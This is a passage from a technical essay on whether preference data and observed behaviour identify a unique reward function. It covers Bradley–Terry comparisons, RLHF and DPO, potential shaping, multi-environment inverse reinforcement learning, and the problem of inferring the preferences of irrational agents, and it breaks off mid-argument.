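# Whether preference data identify a unique target, and what converging on it would mean

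## What preference learning estimates and when its target is identifiable

Preference learning is a family of statistical and machine learning methods that use what people do, choose or rate to infer what they want. Psychologists used some of these methods long before anyone trained a chatbot with them, and companies now use them to train chatbots and recommend products. The target is the quantity that someone using such a method hopes to recover. Most often it is a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome, action or response a number for how good it is.

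Researchers can't observe a reward function directly, so they infer one that might explain the choices they do observe, such as the route a driver took or which of two answers a reader preferred. The reward function is identifiable if unlimited observations of this kind would narrow the possibilities to one.

### Learning from behaviour and learning from comparisons

Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function and searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a policy that someone already follows and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave algorithms for this problem and pointed out that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, a difficulty they called degeneracy. A function that gives zero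 to everything always qualifies, since it makes every behaviour equally good. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that the reward stays undetermined even for an observer with perfect information about the optimal behaviour, so watching for longer does not help.

In the other main form, people make comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. They fitted a reward function to the answers and trained the agent to maximise it. This works for tasks that a person can judge but not demonstrate, such as steering a robot with many joints.

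Chatbot training uses the same idea under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT with about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote examples of good responses, and the team trained a language model to imitate them. Then the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to the same user prompt, so each ranking contained between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores responses. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians,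 still presents this as the standard pipeline, alongside newer alternatives.

The best known alternative is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO keeps the same assumption about how people choose, but its score for a response is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model.

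### What it takes for data to single out a target

Inferring a reward function from data requires an observation model, which is an assumed rule for how a person's reward function produces the choices, ratings or behaviour in the data. One observation model is that the expert always acts optimally. Another is that people usually pick the better answer, and do so more reliably when it is much better.

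Given an observation model, each candidate target implies a distribution of data, which assigns a probability to every record the researchers might collect. A target is identifiable if no two values of it imply the same distribution. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of identification in econometrics, Lewbel (2018) asks whether we would know the parameter if we knew the population that the data come from. No dataset provides that knowledge of the population, which the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who brought the term "identification" into the literature in 1949, described as "the limit approachable but not attainable by extended observation".

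The feasible set consists of all values of the target that imply the same data distribution as the true value. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023), it is the set of reward functions R for which f(R) = f(R*), where f(R) is the data distribution that R would produce and R* is the true reward function. The target is partially identified if the feasible set excludes some values but still has more than one member.

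A consistent estimator is a method whose estimate approaches the true target as the data grow without limit. No such method exists when the target is not identifiable. If two reward functions imply exactly the same distribution of data, any method receives the same kind of input whichever of them is true, so its estimates cannot approach a different answer in each case. Even when the target is identifiable, consistent estimation requires a suitable method and suitable data.

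### The Bradley–Terry model, with numbers

Nearly all work on comparisons uses one observation model. Ernst Zermelo proposed it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two options, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability of choosing A approaches one as A's score rises further above B's. A's score minus B's equals the log odds of choosing A, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other.

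If two answers have scores of 2 and 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 73.1%. Adding 100 to every score changes these two to 102 and 101 but leaves the gap between every pair the same, so every prediction also stays the same. No number of comparisons could therefore favour one set of scores over the other, which means the zero point of the scale is not identifiable.

The unit of the scores is still not identified when the model allows people to differ in how closely their choices follow their values. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension that multiplies the score gap by a sensitivity, β. A rater with a high β nearly always picks the option with the higher score, while a rater with a β near zero picks almost at random. Doubling the gap and halving β leaves their product unchanged, so the model predicts the same choices.

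| Score of A | Score of B | Sensitivity β | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 102 | 101 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 73.1% |

The usual practice is to set β to 1. This fixes the scores except for their zero point, but it also changes what they measure. A gap of 1 between A and B now means that the rater picks A 73.1% of the time. If a careful rater and a distracted one agree on how much better A is than B, their choices will still produce different gaps.

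Shifting or stretching the scale preserves the order of the options and, provided the sensitivity is the same throughout, the ratios between gaps in their scores. Suppose three answers have scores of 3, 2 and 0. The top answer beats the middle one 73.1% of the time, the middle one beats the bottom one 88.1% of the time, and the top one beats the bottom one 95.3% of the time. The log odds are 1, 2 and 3, and the first two add up to the third, as they must if the same scores underlie all three choices. The second gap remains twice the first however the scale is shifted or stretched.

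Preference data don't determine how scores compare across prompts, because contractors compare answers to the same prompt and the scores for each prompt can therefore shift independently. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, states generally that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Suppose the answers to a coding question score 2 and 1 and the answers to a medical question score 5 and 4. If we subtract 10 from both medical scores, the model fits the data exactly as well as before, but the medical answers now score lower than the coding answers instead of higher. The gaps between scores may not be comparable across prompts either. Liu and colleagues note that the same rater can be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others. If sensitivity varies in that way, equal gaps on two prompts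 need not mean equal differences in value.

Fang and colleagues treat the options as points and draw a line between any two that someone has compared. If the lines connect all the points, directly or through other points, then fixing one constant, for instance by making the scores sum to zero, identifies all the scores. If the points fall into separate groups with no lines between them, each group keeps its own free constant. In chatbot data, the responses to each prompt form a separate group.

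A neural network shares parameters across prompts, but according to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, the classical results still limit what it can learn: utilities only up to a shift, and meaningful comparisons only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. A simple case makes this plausible. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and the response. The length of the prompt is the same for both responses, so it cancels from the difference in scores, and the comparisons carry no information about its weight. Any link between scores for different prompts comes from assumptions about how the score depends on its inputs.

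Engineers deal with this by picking a convention. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread, noting that the learning problem did not determine the rewards' position. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the whole reward model by one constant so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average, which does not determine the constants for individual prompts.

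Lewbel calls a convention of this sort a free normalisation when nothing of interest depends on it. It is not free in his example of a survey that asks people whether they would pay more than a stated price for a product. The score there is an amount in dollars, so rescaling it arbitrarily would give the wrong willingness to pay. But the stated price also fixes the unit, and comparisons of two chatbot answers contain nothing that does this.

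### Too little data, no unique answer, or the wrong model

An estimate can go wrong for reasons that call for quite different remedies.

Sometimes the target is identifiable but there is too little data to estimate it. Someone who prefers A to B with probability 73.1% will pick A five times out of five about one time in five. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to those five choices alone gives an infinite gap between the scores of A and B, because a larger gap always makes five straight wins for A more likely. With more comparisons, B will eventually get a vote and the estimate will become finite.

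When the target is not identifiable, collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not help to identify it. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski, 2022) distinguishes statistical problems, which shrink as observations accumulate, from identification problems, which can be reduced only by stronger assumptions or a different kind of data. A million more choices between the same kinds of answer would give a more precise estimate of the 73.1%, but would not show whether the underlying values are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101.

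A wrong observation model is harder to detect, because the estimate can still look excellent. Christiano and colleagues modified the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that the person answers at random on 10% of questions, because people make occasional slips however obvious the choice. Suppose a judge picks A over B 94% of the time. The score gap is 2.75 under the plain formula and 4.49 under the modified one. Both formulas reproduce the 94% exactly, and with enough data each gives its own estimate with a tiny margin of error, even though at most one of the estimates is right about the judge.

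AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) argues that misspecification is normal in learning from behaviour. Most algorithms rely on one of three simple models, all of which in effect assume that the person is optimal apart from some noise, and real people are more complicated than that. Models of comparisons can be misspecified too. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Even with unlimited data, a learner then approaches only the best-fitting scores, meaning those that come closest to the choices by the learner's own measure of error.

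The remedies also conflict with each other. Setting β to 1 makes the unit definite but adds an assumption about people that may be false. Much of the dispute over what preference data can establish is about how many such assumptions to make.

### Which target?

So far the target has been a single reward function, but people who train models on preferences may be aiming for any of several targets. Liu and colleagues think choosing among these targets is a harder problem for statisticians than fitting a richer model. Four of them matter most.

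- One person's reward function. This is what inverse reinforcement learning seeks when it watches a single expert, and what comparisons are about when one judge supplies them all.
- A population's average utility, the mean over everyone in it of how much each person values an option. Pooling many people's comparisons does not automatically deliver this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the pooled score reflects an aggregation rule, which depends on the sampling, the label model and the loss function, where people disagree.
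- The probability of each choice: how often people who see A and B would pick A. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, take this as the basic thing that comparison data encode. It has no arbitrary zero or unit, and for pairs that occur in the data it is identifiable whether or not any scores exist.
- What people would want on reflection, with more time and better information than they had when they chose.

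The probability of a choice is the easiest of these to learn and probably the least interesting, since people can choose badly. What people would want on reflection is among the hardest to learn and probably among the most interesting. Contractors' clicks record what they preferred at that moment, and inferring their considered judgement requires a further assumption about how the two are related, one that the click data cannot be used to test. Ouyang and colleagues described their procedure as aligning the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than with any broader notion of human values.

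### Four questions for any case

With the target settled, four questions are worth putting to any use of preference data:

1. What did the researchers observe?
2. What did they assume about the person?
3. What would stay undetermined even with unlimited data of this kind?
4. Does that matter for what they want to do with the result?

People often skip the last question, but answering it can show that an alarming result is harmless. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity doesn't matter if every reward function in the feasible set leads to the same outcome in the intended application. For example, an engineer who wants only the best policy can use any reward function that has the same best policy as the true one.

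Chatbot training passes this test for the zero point. Rafailov and colleagues give the formula for the policy that best trades off score against drift. Each response's probability is its probability under the starting model multiplied by exp(score ÷ penalty weight), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Adding 100 to every score for a prompt multiplies every term by the same factor, which the rescaling removes, so the trained chatbot is identical.

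The unit of the scores affects how the trained chatbot behaves. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers and the penalty weight is 1. If the scores differ by 1, the trained chatbot gives the better answer 73.1% of the time, and if they differ by 2, it does so 88.1% of the time. An engineer can undo the doubling by also doubling the penalty weight, and in practice engineers tune that weight anyway, so the missing unit may do little harm. Still, the comparisons do not determine how strongly training should favor the higher-scoring answer. An engineer who wants to use the same scores to find the prompts that the chatbot handles worst also needs a common zero point across prompts, which comparisons within each prompt do not provide.

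## An expert's behaviour seen in one environment, then in two

The simplest case for inverse reinforcement learning is a single expert acting in a setting that the researchers fully understand. They model the setting as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each possible next state that depends only on the current state and the action taken. Each step brings a reward, and a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as the same reward now, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

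For example, a taxi driver might wait at either the station or the airport. Every hour she can stay or drive to the other place, so there are two states and two actions. With a discount factor of 0.9, earning 1 every hour forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Her policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected discounted total starting from either place.

Suppose an expert always drives from the station to the airport and then stays there. Ng and Russell asked which reward functions make this policy optimal.

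### What an optimal expert reveals

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's answer for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal for the rewards R if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward of each state, and I is the identity matrix. P_a gives the transition probabilities when the expert takes action a in every state, and P_π gives them when she follows her policy. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is her expected total discounted reward from each state. Multiplying it by P_π or P_a averages those totals over the states that her own action or action a could lead to. So the inequality requires that, in every state, her own action leads to states at least as good on average as those any other action leads to.

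If an hour at the station pays x and an hour at the airport pays y, the whole condition reduces to y ≥ x. Her behaviour shows that the airport is at least as good as the station, and nothing more. The all-zero reward passes, as it does in every problem. Multiplying a reward that fits by a positive number gives another that fits, since it multiplies every total alike. Adding 1 to the reward in both places adds 10 to every total and changes no decision. (This last point relies on the driver never retiring. If she could stop work, an extra 1 per hour would be a reason to carry on.)

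The reward is even less constrained if it can depend on the action too. Suppose the airport pays 1 an hour and the station nothing. Driving to the airport is then worth 9, before any toll, to a driver at the station, so she would make the trip whether the toll was 0 or 8. We can't infer the toll from her choice, because an expert who never makes a mistake gives no sign of how close her decisions were.

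Ng and Russell used a tie-break to choose among rewards that fit the expert's behaviour equally well. As Amin and Singh describe it, the algorithm selects a reward under which the expert's actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin, and it penalises large rewards. Given unlimited data, a learner that uses this rule will settle on one reward, but a different tie-break would have led it to another from the same data.

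### Potential shaping

Rescaling and constants are easy to recognise as mere changes of unit and zero point. Potential shaping is harder to spot. Skalse and colleagues credit it to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. Choose any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and replace the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

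Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The positive term in each bracket cancels the negative term in the next, and the discount shrinks the final term toward zero as the run gets longer, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. The expert can't choose where she starts, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

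The taxi driver's plain reward is 1 for each hour she stays at the airport and 0 for everything else. The station has a potential of 0 and the airport has a potential of 20. The totals in the table assume that she takes the action once and then acts optimally.

| Place and action | Plain reward | Shaped reward | Total, plain | Total, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station, stay | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
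| Station, drive to airport | 0 | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Airport, stay | 1 | −1 | 10 | −10 |
| Airport, drive back | 0 | −20 | 8.1 | −11.9 |

The driver likes being at the airport under the plain reward but dislikes it under the shaped reward, where she stays only because leaving carries a penalty of 20. Yet driving to the airport and staying there is the best policy under both rewards, and by the same margins, 0.9 at the station and 1.9 at the airport. Even an expert whose mistakes depended on these margins would therefore behave identically under the two rewards.

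### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues check whether the ambiguity matters for a given use by sorting reward functions into classes in two ways. The first is by data source, where each class is a feasible set. The second is by intended use, where two rewards are in the same class if they lead to the same result. The data are good enough for the use if every class of the data source lies inside a single class of the use.

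This also gives a way to compare data sources. One source is strictly more informative than another if its classes subdivide the other's. Nothing computed from a source can be less ambiguous than the source, so no algorithm can split a class that the data do not split.

A very large class of rewards is consistent with an optimal expert's behaviour. A reward belongs to this class if each state can be assigned a value such that the expert's actions achieve it exactly and all other actions fall short. They can fall short by any amount, which is why the toll could be 0 or 8.

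The classes are much smaller for an expert who makes mistakes but follows a known softmax rule, choosing better actions more often. According to Skalse and colleagues, only two kinds of change to the reward then leave the behaviour the same: potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible next states of a single action while keeping the action's average reward the same. For example, if a drive reaches the airport 80% of the time, adding 10 to the reward for arriving and subtracting 40 from the reward for failing averages out to zero, so the driver's behaviour doesn't change.

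Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that for a softmax expert this ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same, because all the rewards in a class rank all policies in the same order. For an optimal expert, the rewards in a class agree on the best policies but, except in trivial environments, can disagree about the rest. This can matter in practice because reinforcement learning often stops at a policy that is good but not optimal.

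### Why the recommendations can change in a new environment

People often want a reward function so they can use it in a different environment. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so past behaviour is a poor guide to a new policy's effects. A forecaster who knew what people wanted could work out how they would behave under the new policy.

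Suppose a firm learns one of the two taxi rewards from the driver and then applies it with a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9. Under the plain reward, the best plan stays the same. Under the shaped reward, staying at the airport for ever now carries a total penalty of 100, while leaving carries a one-time penalty of 20. The best plan is then to leave the airport, or never to go there, which reverses both recommendations.

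If the discount factor stays at 0.9 but roadworks turn back half of all drives to the airport, the driver should still go to the airport and stay there under the plain reward. The shaped reward gives 18 for driving to the airport, but every drive in the original data succeeded, so the data could not show whether the 18 was for setting off or for arriving. If it was for arriving, the shaping still cancels and the best plan is the same. If it was for setting off, the driver gets 18 for every attempt and needs two attempts on average, so she gains an average of 36 per crossing and loses 20 each time she goes back. Her best plan is then to shuttle back and forth. Starting from the airport, this has a total discounted value of about 36, compared with −10 for staying.

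Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Whatever average rewards we choose in the new environment for the state-action pairs whose transition probabilities have changed, some reward function fits the original data perfectly and gives exactly those averages. They note that this result relies on rewards that can depend on the next state. The shuttling driver shows that a milder version of the problem remains without such rewards, since her reward of 18 for setting off depends only on where she is and what she does.

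Skalse and Abate measure how differently two rewards rank policies on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that one ranking is the exact reverse of the other. In the original environment, this distance is zero between any two rewards in the class that a softmax expert's behaviour leaves possible. After any change in the transition probabilities, however small, each such class contains pairs of rewards whose distance is arbitrarily close to 1. The same is true after any change in the discount factor, provided the expert's actions affect where it goes.

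These theorems are about the worst members of a class and do not show that a learner will pick one. An engineer who prefers simple rewards might well settle on "1 for each hour at the airport", which transfers perfectly. But that choice would rest on the preference for simplicity, which the driver's behaviour could not confirm.

### All the rewards that fit a softmax expert

To see how more data could help, it is useful to know exactly what is missing. Cao and colleagues study an expert who maximises her reward plus a bonus for varying her actions. The bonus is λ times the entropy of her choices, a measure of how evenly she spreads them. Such an expert chooses action a in state s with probability

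π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ),

where Q(s, a) is the discounted total, bonuses included, from taking action a and then continuing as well as possible, and V(s) is the total from state s before she has chosen. With two actions this is the logistic function of the Bradley–Terry model, applied to the difference between two long-run totals. With λ = 1, the plain reward and a discount factor of 0.9, the taxi driver leaves the station 66.5% of the time and stays at the airport 84.4% of the time.

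Q(s, a) is the immediate reward f(s, a) plus γ times the average of V over the next states. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where the sum runs over next states s′, T(s′|s, a) is the probability of reaching s′, and v stands in for V. Unlimited observation reveals π and T, since the researchers can simply count how often each action and each transition occurs. Nothing in the behaviour reveals V. Cao and colleagues prove that every choice of v gives exactly one reward that fits, and that no other rewards fit.

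Counting unknowns gives the same answer. The taxi problem has four unknown rewards, one for each combination of place and action. Behaviour supplies two independent probabilities, one for each place. That leaves two free numbers, the values of v at the station and the airport. In general, there is one free number per state.

Setting v to zero everywhere gives f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s). For the driver, this means rewards of −1.09 for staying at the station, −0.41 for driving to the airport, −0.17 for staying there and −1.86 for driving back. With these rewards, she likes some actions more than others but doesn't care where they take her. Cao and colleagues point out that many "maximum entropy" methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly assume that the expert is short-sighted in this way.

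They also tested the problem numerically, on a randomly generated environment with ten states and five actions. They gave a program the expert's exact policy and the exact transition probabilities, and used it to search from six random starting points for a reward that would reproduce the policy. The action probabilities matched the expert's to roughly one part in ten thousand, but the recovered reward was wrong.

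### What a second discount factor or environment adds

The expert's choices depend on both the reward she gets now and the rewards she expects later. If we also observe behaviour driven by the same reward under a different discount factor, the balance between the two changes, and we can begin to tell them apart.

Suppose a second taxi driver has the same reward and the same λ as the first but a discount factor of 0.5. She leaves the station 58.6% of the time if that reward is the plain one and more than 99.9% of the time if it is the shaped one, whereas the first driver behaves identically under both.

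A little algebra shows that no ambiguity remains except for a constant. Imagine two rewards that both fit both drivers. By the formula above, their difference must equal w(s) minus 0.9 times the average of w at the next state, for some function w. It must also equal u(s) minus 0.5 times the average of u at the next state, for some function u. When a driver stays put, s and s′ are the same, so 0.1w(s) = 0.5u(s) and u is one fifth of w. When she drives from the station to the airport, the two expressions give

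w(station) − 0.9w(airport) = 0.2w(station) − 0.1w(airport),

which simplifies to w(station) = w(airport). With w the same in both places, the two rewards can differ only by a constant.

Cao and colleagues prove the general result for two experts who share a reward but have different discount factors or transition probabilities. If the environments differ enough, either the reward is identifiable up to a constant or no reward fits both experts. When no reward fits, at least one assumption is false, so the second expert also provides a partial check on the method. In their ten-state example, the original policy had a discount factor of 0.95, and they added a second with 0.25. The program then consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller than before.

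Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "differ enough" into a condition that a computer can check. For each action a, write the block

[I − γ₁T¹ₐ , I − γ₂T²ₐ],

where T¹ₐ and T²ₐ are the transition tables for that action in the two environments. Stack the blocks for all the actions on top of one another. With |S| states the resulting matrix has 2|S| columns, one for each unknown value of v in each environment. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that the equations leave only one of the unknown directions free. The taxi matrix has four columns and rank 3, so it passes.

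When only the discount factor differs, the condition is simpler. The differences between one action's transition table and each of the others, stacked into a single matrix, must have rank |S| − 1. In effect, the actions must lead to sufficiently different places. If staying and driving both took the driver to the airport, observing the driver under a second discount factor would add no information.

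Rolland and colleagues confirmed the condition in 100 random environments with 18 states and five actions, where the rank was always the required 35. They also tested a grid of 100 squares in which a move sometimes strays to a neighbouring square. Two experts were enough to recover the reward up to a constant, whether they differed in their rates of stray moves (40% and 20%) or in their discount factors.

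### When no number of experts is enough

This approach fails in some environments. Rolland and colleagues show that if part of the state changes by itself, unaffected by the expert's actions or by the rest of the state, no number of experts can identify the reward, even up to a constant. Weather is an example. If the driver gets an extra 5 on rainy days whatever she does, the bonus gives her no reason to act differently in any environment, so her behaviour can't show how good rainy days are compared with dry ones. The prompts in chatbot training raise a similar difficulty, since choosing between two answers doesn't change the prompt.

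A learner may still be able to act optimally elsewhere without knowing how the driver feels about rain. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition for when every reward that fits the observed experts leads to optimal behaviour in a particular new environment. Roughly, it holds when watching another expert in the new environment would not narrow the possible rewards any further.

They tested it by adding wind to the grid, which pushed the agent one square in a random direction and brought the number of states to 400. The reward was never identifiable. But after four experts with different wind patterns, further experts added nothing, and a reward fitted to those four produced the right policy under new wind patterns. They conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on how many values the wind can take.

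Their other example was a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity rises and falls for reasons outside its control. With two experts and 400 states, the matrix had rank 552, well short of the 799 required. Even so, the fitted rewards correctly predicted the firm's behaviour in a third environment where productivity shocks were 15 times as large as in the more volatile of the first two. The fitted rewards would therefore be enough for an economist who wanted to forecast investment, but not for one who wanted to know how much the firm's owners gain from a boom.

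### Getting by with one environment

Stronger assumptions about the reward can also remove the ambiguity. In the investment model, Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, existing capital after depreciation, and new investment. Their method then recovered the weights exactly. The assumption fixed even the constant, because no weighted sum of these quantities is the same in every situation.

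Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues show that a single softmax expert can then be enough, if the actions lead to sufficiently varied places. This assumption can sometimes be tested. If the taxi driver cared only about where she was, her odds of being at the airport in the next hour would be the same from the station as from the airport, because she can choose the same destinations from both. Her odds are about 2 to 1 from the station and 5.4 to 1 from the airport, so no state-only reward fits her behaviour.

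A deadline can also help identify the reward. Cao and colleagues extend a result from *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021), who studied experts with a fixed number of steps left and a reward that stays the same from step to step. Suppose the taxi driver has two hours left in her shift and nothing afterwards matters to her. In the last hour she considers only the immediate reward, so her choices reveal how the rewards for staying and driving compare in each place. An hour earlier she also considers where she will be for the last hour. The change in her choices shows how much more she would value starting the last hour at the airport, so the rewards at the two places can be compared. Two hours are enough here to identify the reward up to a constant, though researchers would need to watch many shifts.

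Kim and colleagues studied environments where the outcome of each action is certain. Cao and colleagues extended this work to random outcomes and any known final reward, subject to conditions on which states the expert can reach and when.

### Letting the learner choose the environments

The researchers discussed so far used whatever environments were available. Amin and Singh instead let the learner design the environments in which it observes the expert. They assume that the expert acts optimally and that her reward depends only on the state.

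Amin and Singh separate two sources of ambiguity about an expert's reward. The first, which they consider superficial, is that rewards differing only in their zero point and unit recommend the same behaviour in every possible environment. The second is that one environment is not informative enough. Observing the expert in well-chosen further environments can remove this second ambiguity.

If the learner can choose any transition probabilities, the procedure is short. The learner first pairs up the states and lets the expert either stay where she is or switch to the other state in the pair. Her choice shows which she prefers, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar search finds the worst. For every other state, the learner then offers a choice between staying there permanently and a gamble that leads permanently to either the best state or the worst. The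 learner adjusts the odds until she is nearly indifferent, which shows where the state lies between the two. For example, if the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, and she is indifferent between a state and a gamble with a 30% chance of the best, then that state is worth 0.3.

The learner can test all the states at once, so the number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, roughly 20 environments would be enough. However, no procedure can rule out that the expert is indifferent to everything, because an indifferent expert may behave in any way, including like someone with strong preferences.

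Amin and Singh concede that such complete control is unrealistic, so they also tested a learner that could only put up walls in a ten-by-ten maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They measured the error on the worst-estimated square. When the learner saw only one maze, the lowest error across 100 random mazes and a range of settings was above 5. When it chose 25 informative mazes, the error was 0.27. The better of two methods that picked mazes at random had an error of 0.97 after 25 mazes, which the selective learner reached after 16.

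### What these results take for granted

All of these results assume that the researchers know the transition probabilities. They can estimate them from observation, but small errors can make a rank condition appear to hold when it does not. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin based on the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how close the matrix is to losing the rank it needs. For the drivers with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, this value is 0.33, and the test tolerates errors of up to about 0.18 in the transition tables. If the discount factors were 0.9 and 0.89, the tolerance would fall to about 0.004, so two experts this similar would barely constrain the reward in practice, even though they identify it in theory.

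The discount factors are a bigger worry, because they describe the expert's mind and researchers cannot observe them directly. Skalse and Abate find that even a slightly wrong discount factor or transition table can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They also cite a large body of behavioural research suggesting that people do not discount at a constant rate. Using two discount factors is therefore a less convincing way to infer a person's reward than using two physical environments, whose differences researchers can at least measure.

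The reward must also be the same in both environments. If two drivers want different things, pooling their behaviour will not always reveal a contradiction. The taxi problem has four equations, and the unknown values can be adjusted to fit three of them, so only one check can expose a difference. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one expert whose environment changes over time, which avoids comparing different people but requires her tastes to stay the same throughout.

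Finally, researchers must know how the expert turns rewards into choices. Cao and colleagues recover the reward's unit only because they take λ as given. Doubling every reward and doubling λ leaves the behaviour unchanged, just as doubling a score gap and halving β does for comparisons. Rolland and colleagues show that their results still hold if entropy is replaced by another known bonus for varied behaviour from a broad mathematical family. Those results do not cover a person whose decision rule is unknown.

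## A person whose mistakes follow an unknown pattern

Suppose Maria smokes a cigarette every evening. She may enjoy it more than she minds the risk to her health. Or she may mind the risk more and smoke anyway, because the pleasure is immediate and the harm is years away. A learner that models her as rational will infer that smoking is worth it to her, while one that correctly models how heavily she favours the present may infer that it isn't. If the pattern of her mistakes is unknown, the learner has to infer both that pattern and her preferences from the same behaviour.

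*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair made up of a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is the rule that turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's biases and limitations. A pair fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π. With the taxi driver, researchers knew the planner, and only R was unknown.

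At least four pairs fit Maria's evening cigarette. In the table, not smoking is worth 0.

| Planner | Effect of smoking now | Effect later | Total | Why Maria smokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the better option | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 is more than 0 |
| Present-biased: counts later effects at 40% | 1 | −2 | −1 | It feels like 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |
| Perverse: picks the worse option | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 is less than 0 |
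| Indifferent: smokes whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | She always smokes |

An assistant that wanted the best for Maria should leave her alone if she is a rational smoker and help her quit if she is present-biased or perverse. If her rewards are all zero, nothing the assistant does matters to her.

### Why more behaviour does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy, given the right planner. The proof is that, for any policy, one can define a planner that produces it whatever reward function it receives. If the policy is smoking every evening, this planner still produces it when given a reward function that makes smoking a disaster, so the planner and reward function together fit the policy.

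Further observation cannot rule the pair out, because the theorem already assumes that the learner knows what Maria would do in every situation. If she buys packs of ten although packs of twenty cost less per cigarette, she seems to be trying to ration herself, but a rational smoker who likes small packs might do the same. Telling her doctor that she wishes she could stop is also behaviour, and a contented smoker who wanted the doctor's approval might say it too.

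When researchers know the decision rule, a second environment can identify the reward up to a constant. When they don't know the rule, it can't, even if they assume that the person plans the same way everywhere. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) points out that someone who perfectly maximises R and someone who perfectly minimises −R would behave identically in every environment.

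The assistant could have high regret, which is the gap between the reward its policy earns and the most that any policy could earn. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour gives it at least half the largest possible regret.

### The argument that simplicity does not help

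A planner that smokes regardless of the reward looks contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's second theorem states that this preference won't solve the learner's problem. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. The argument has four steps.

1. Any pair that fits can produce the policy with one short extra instruction: apply the planner to the reward function. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy.
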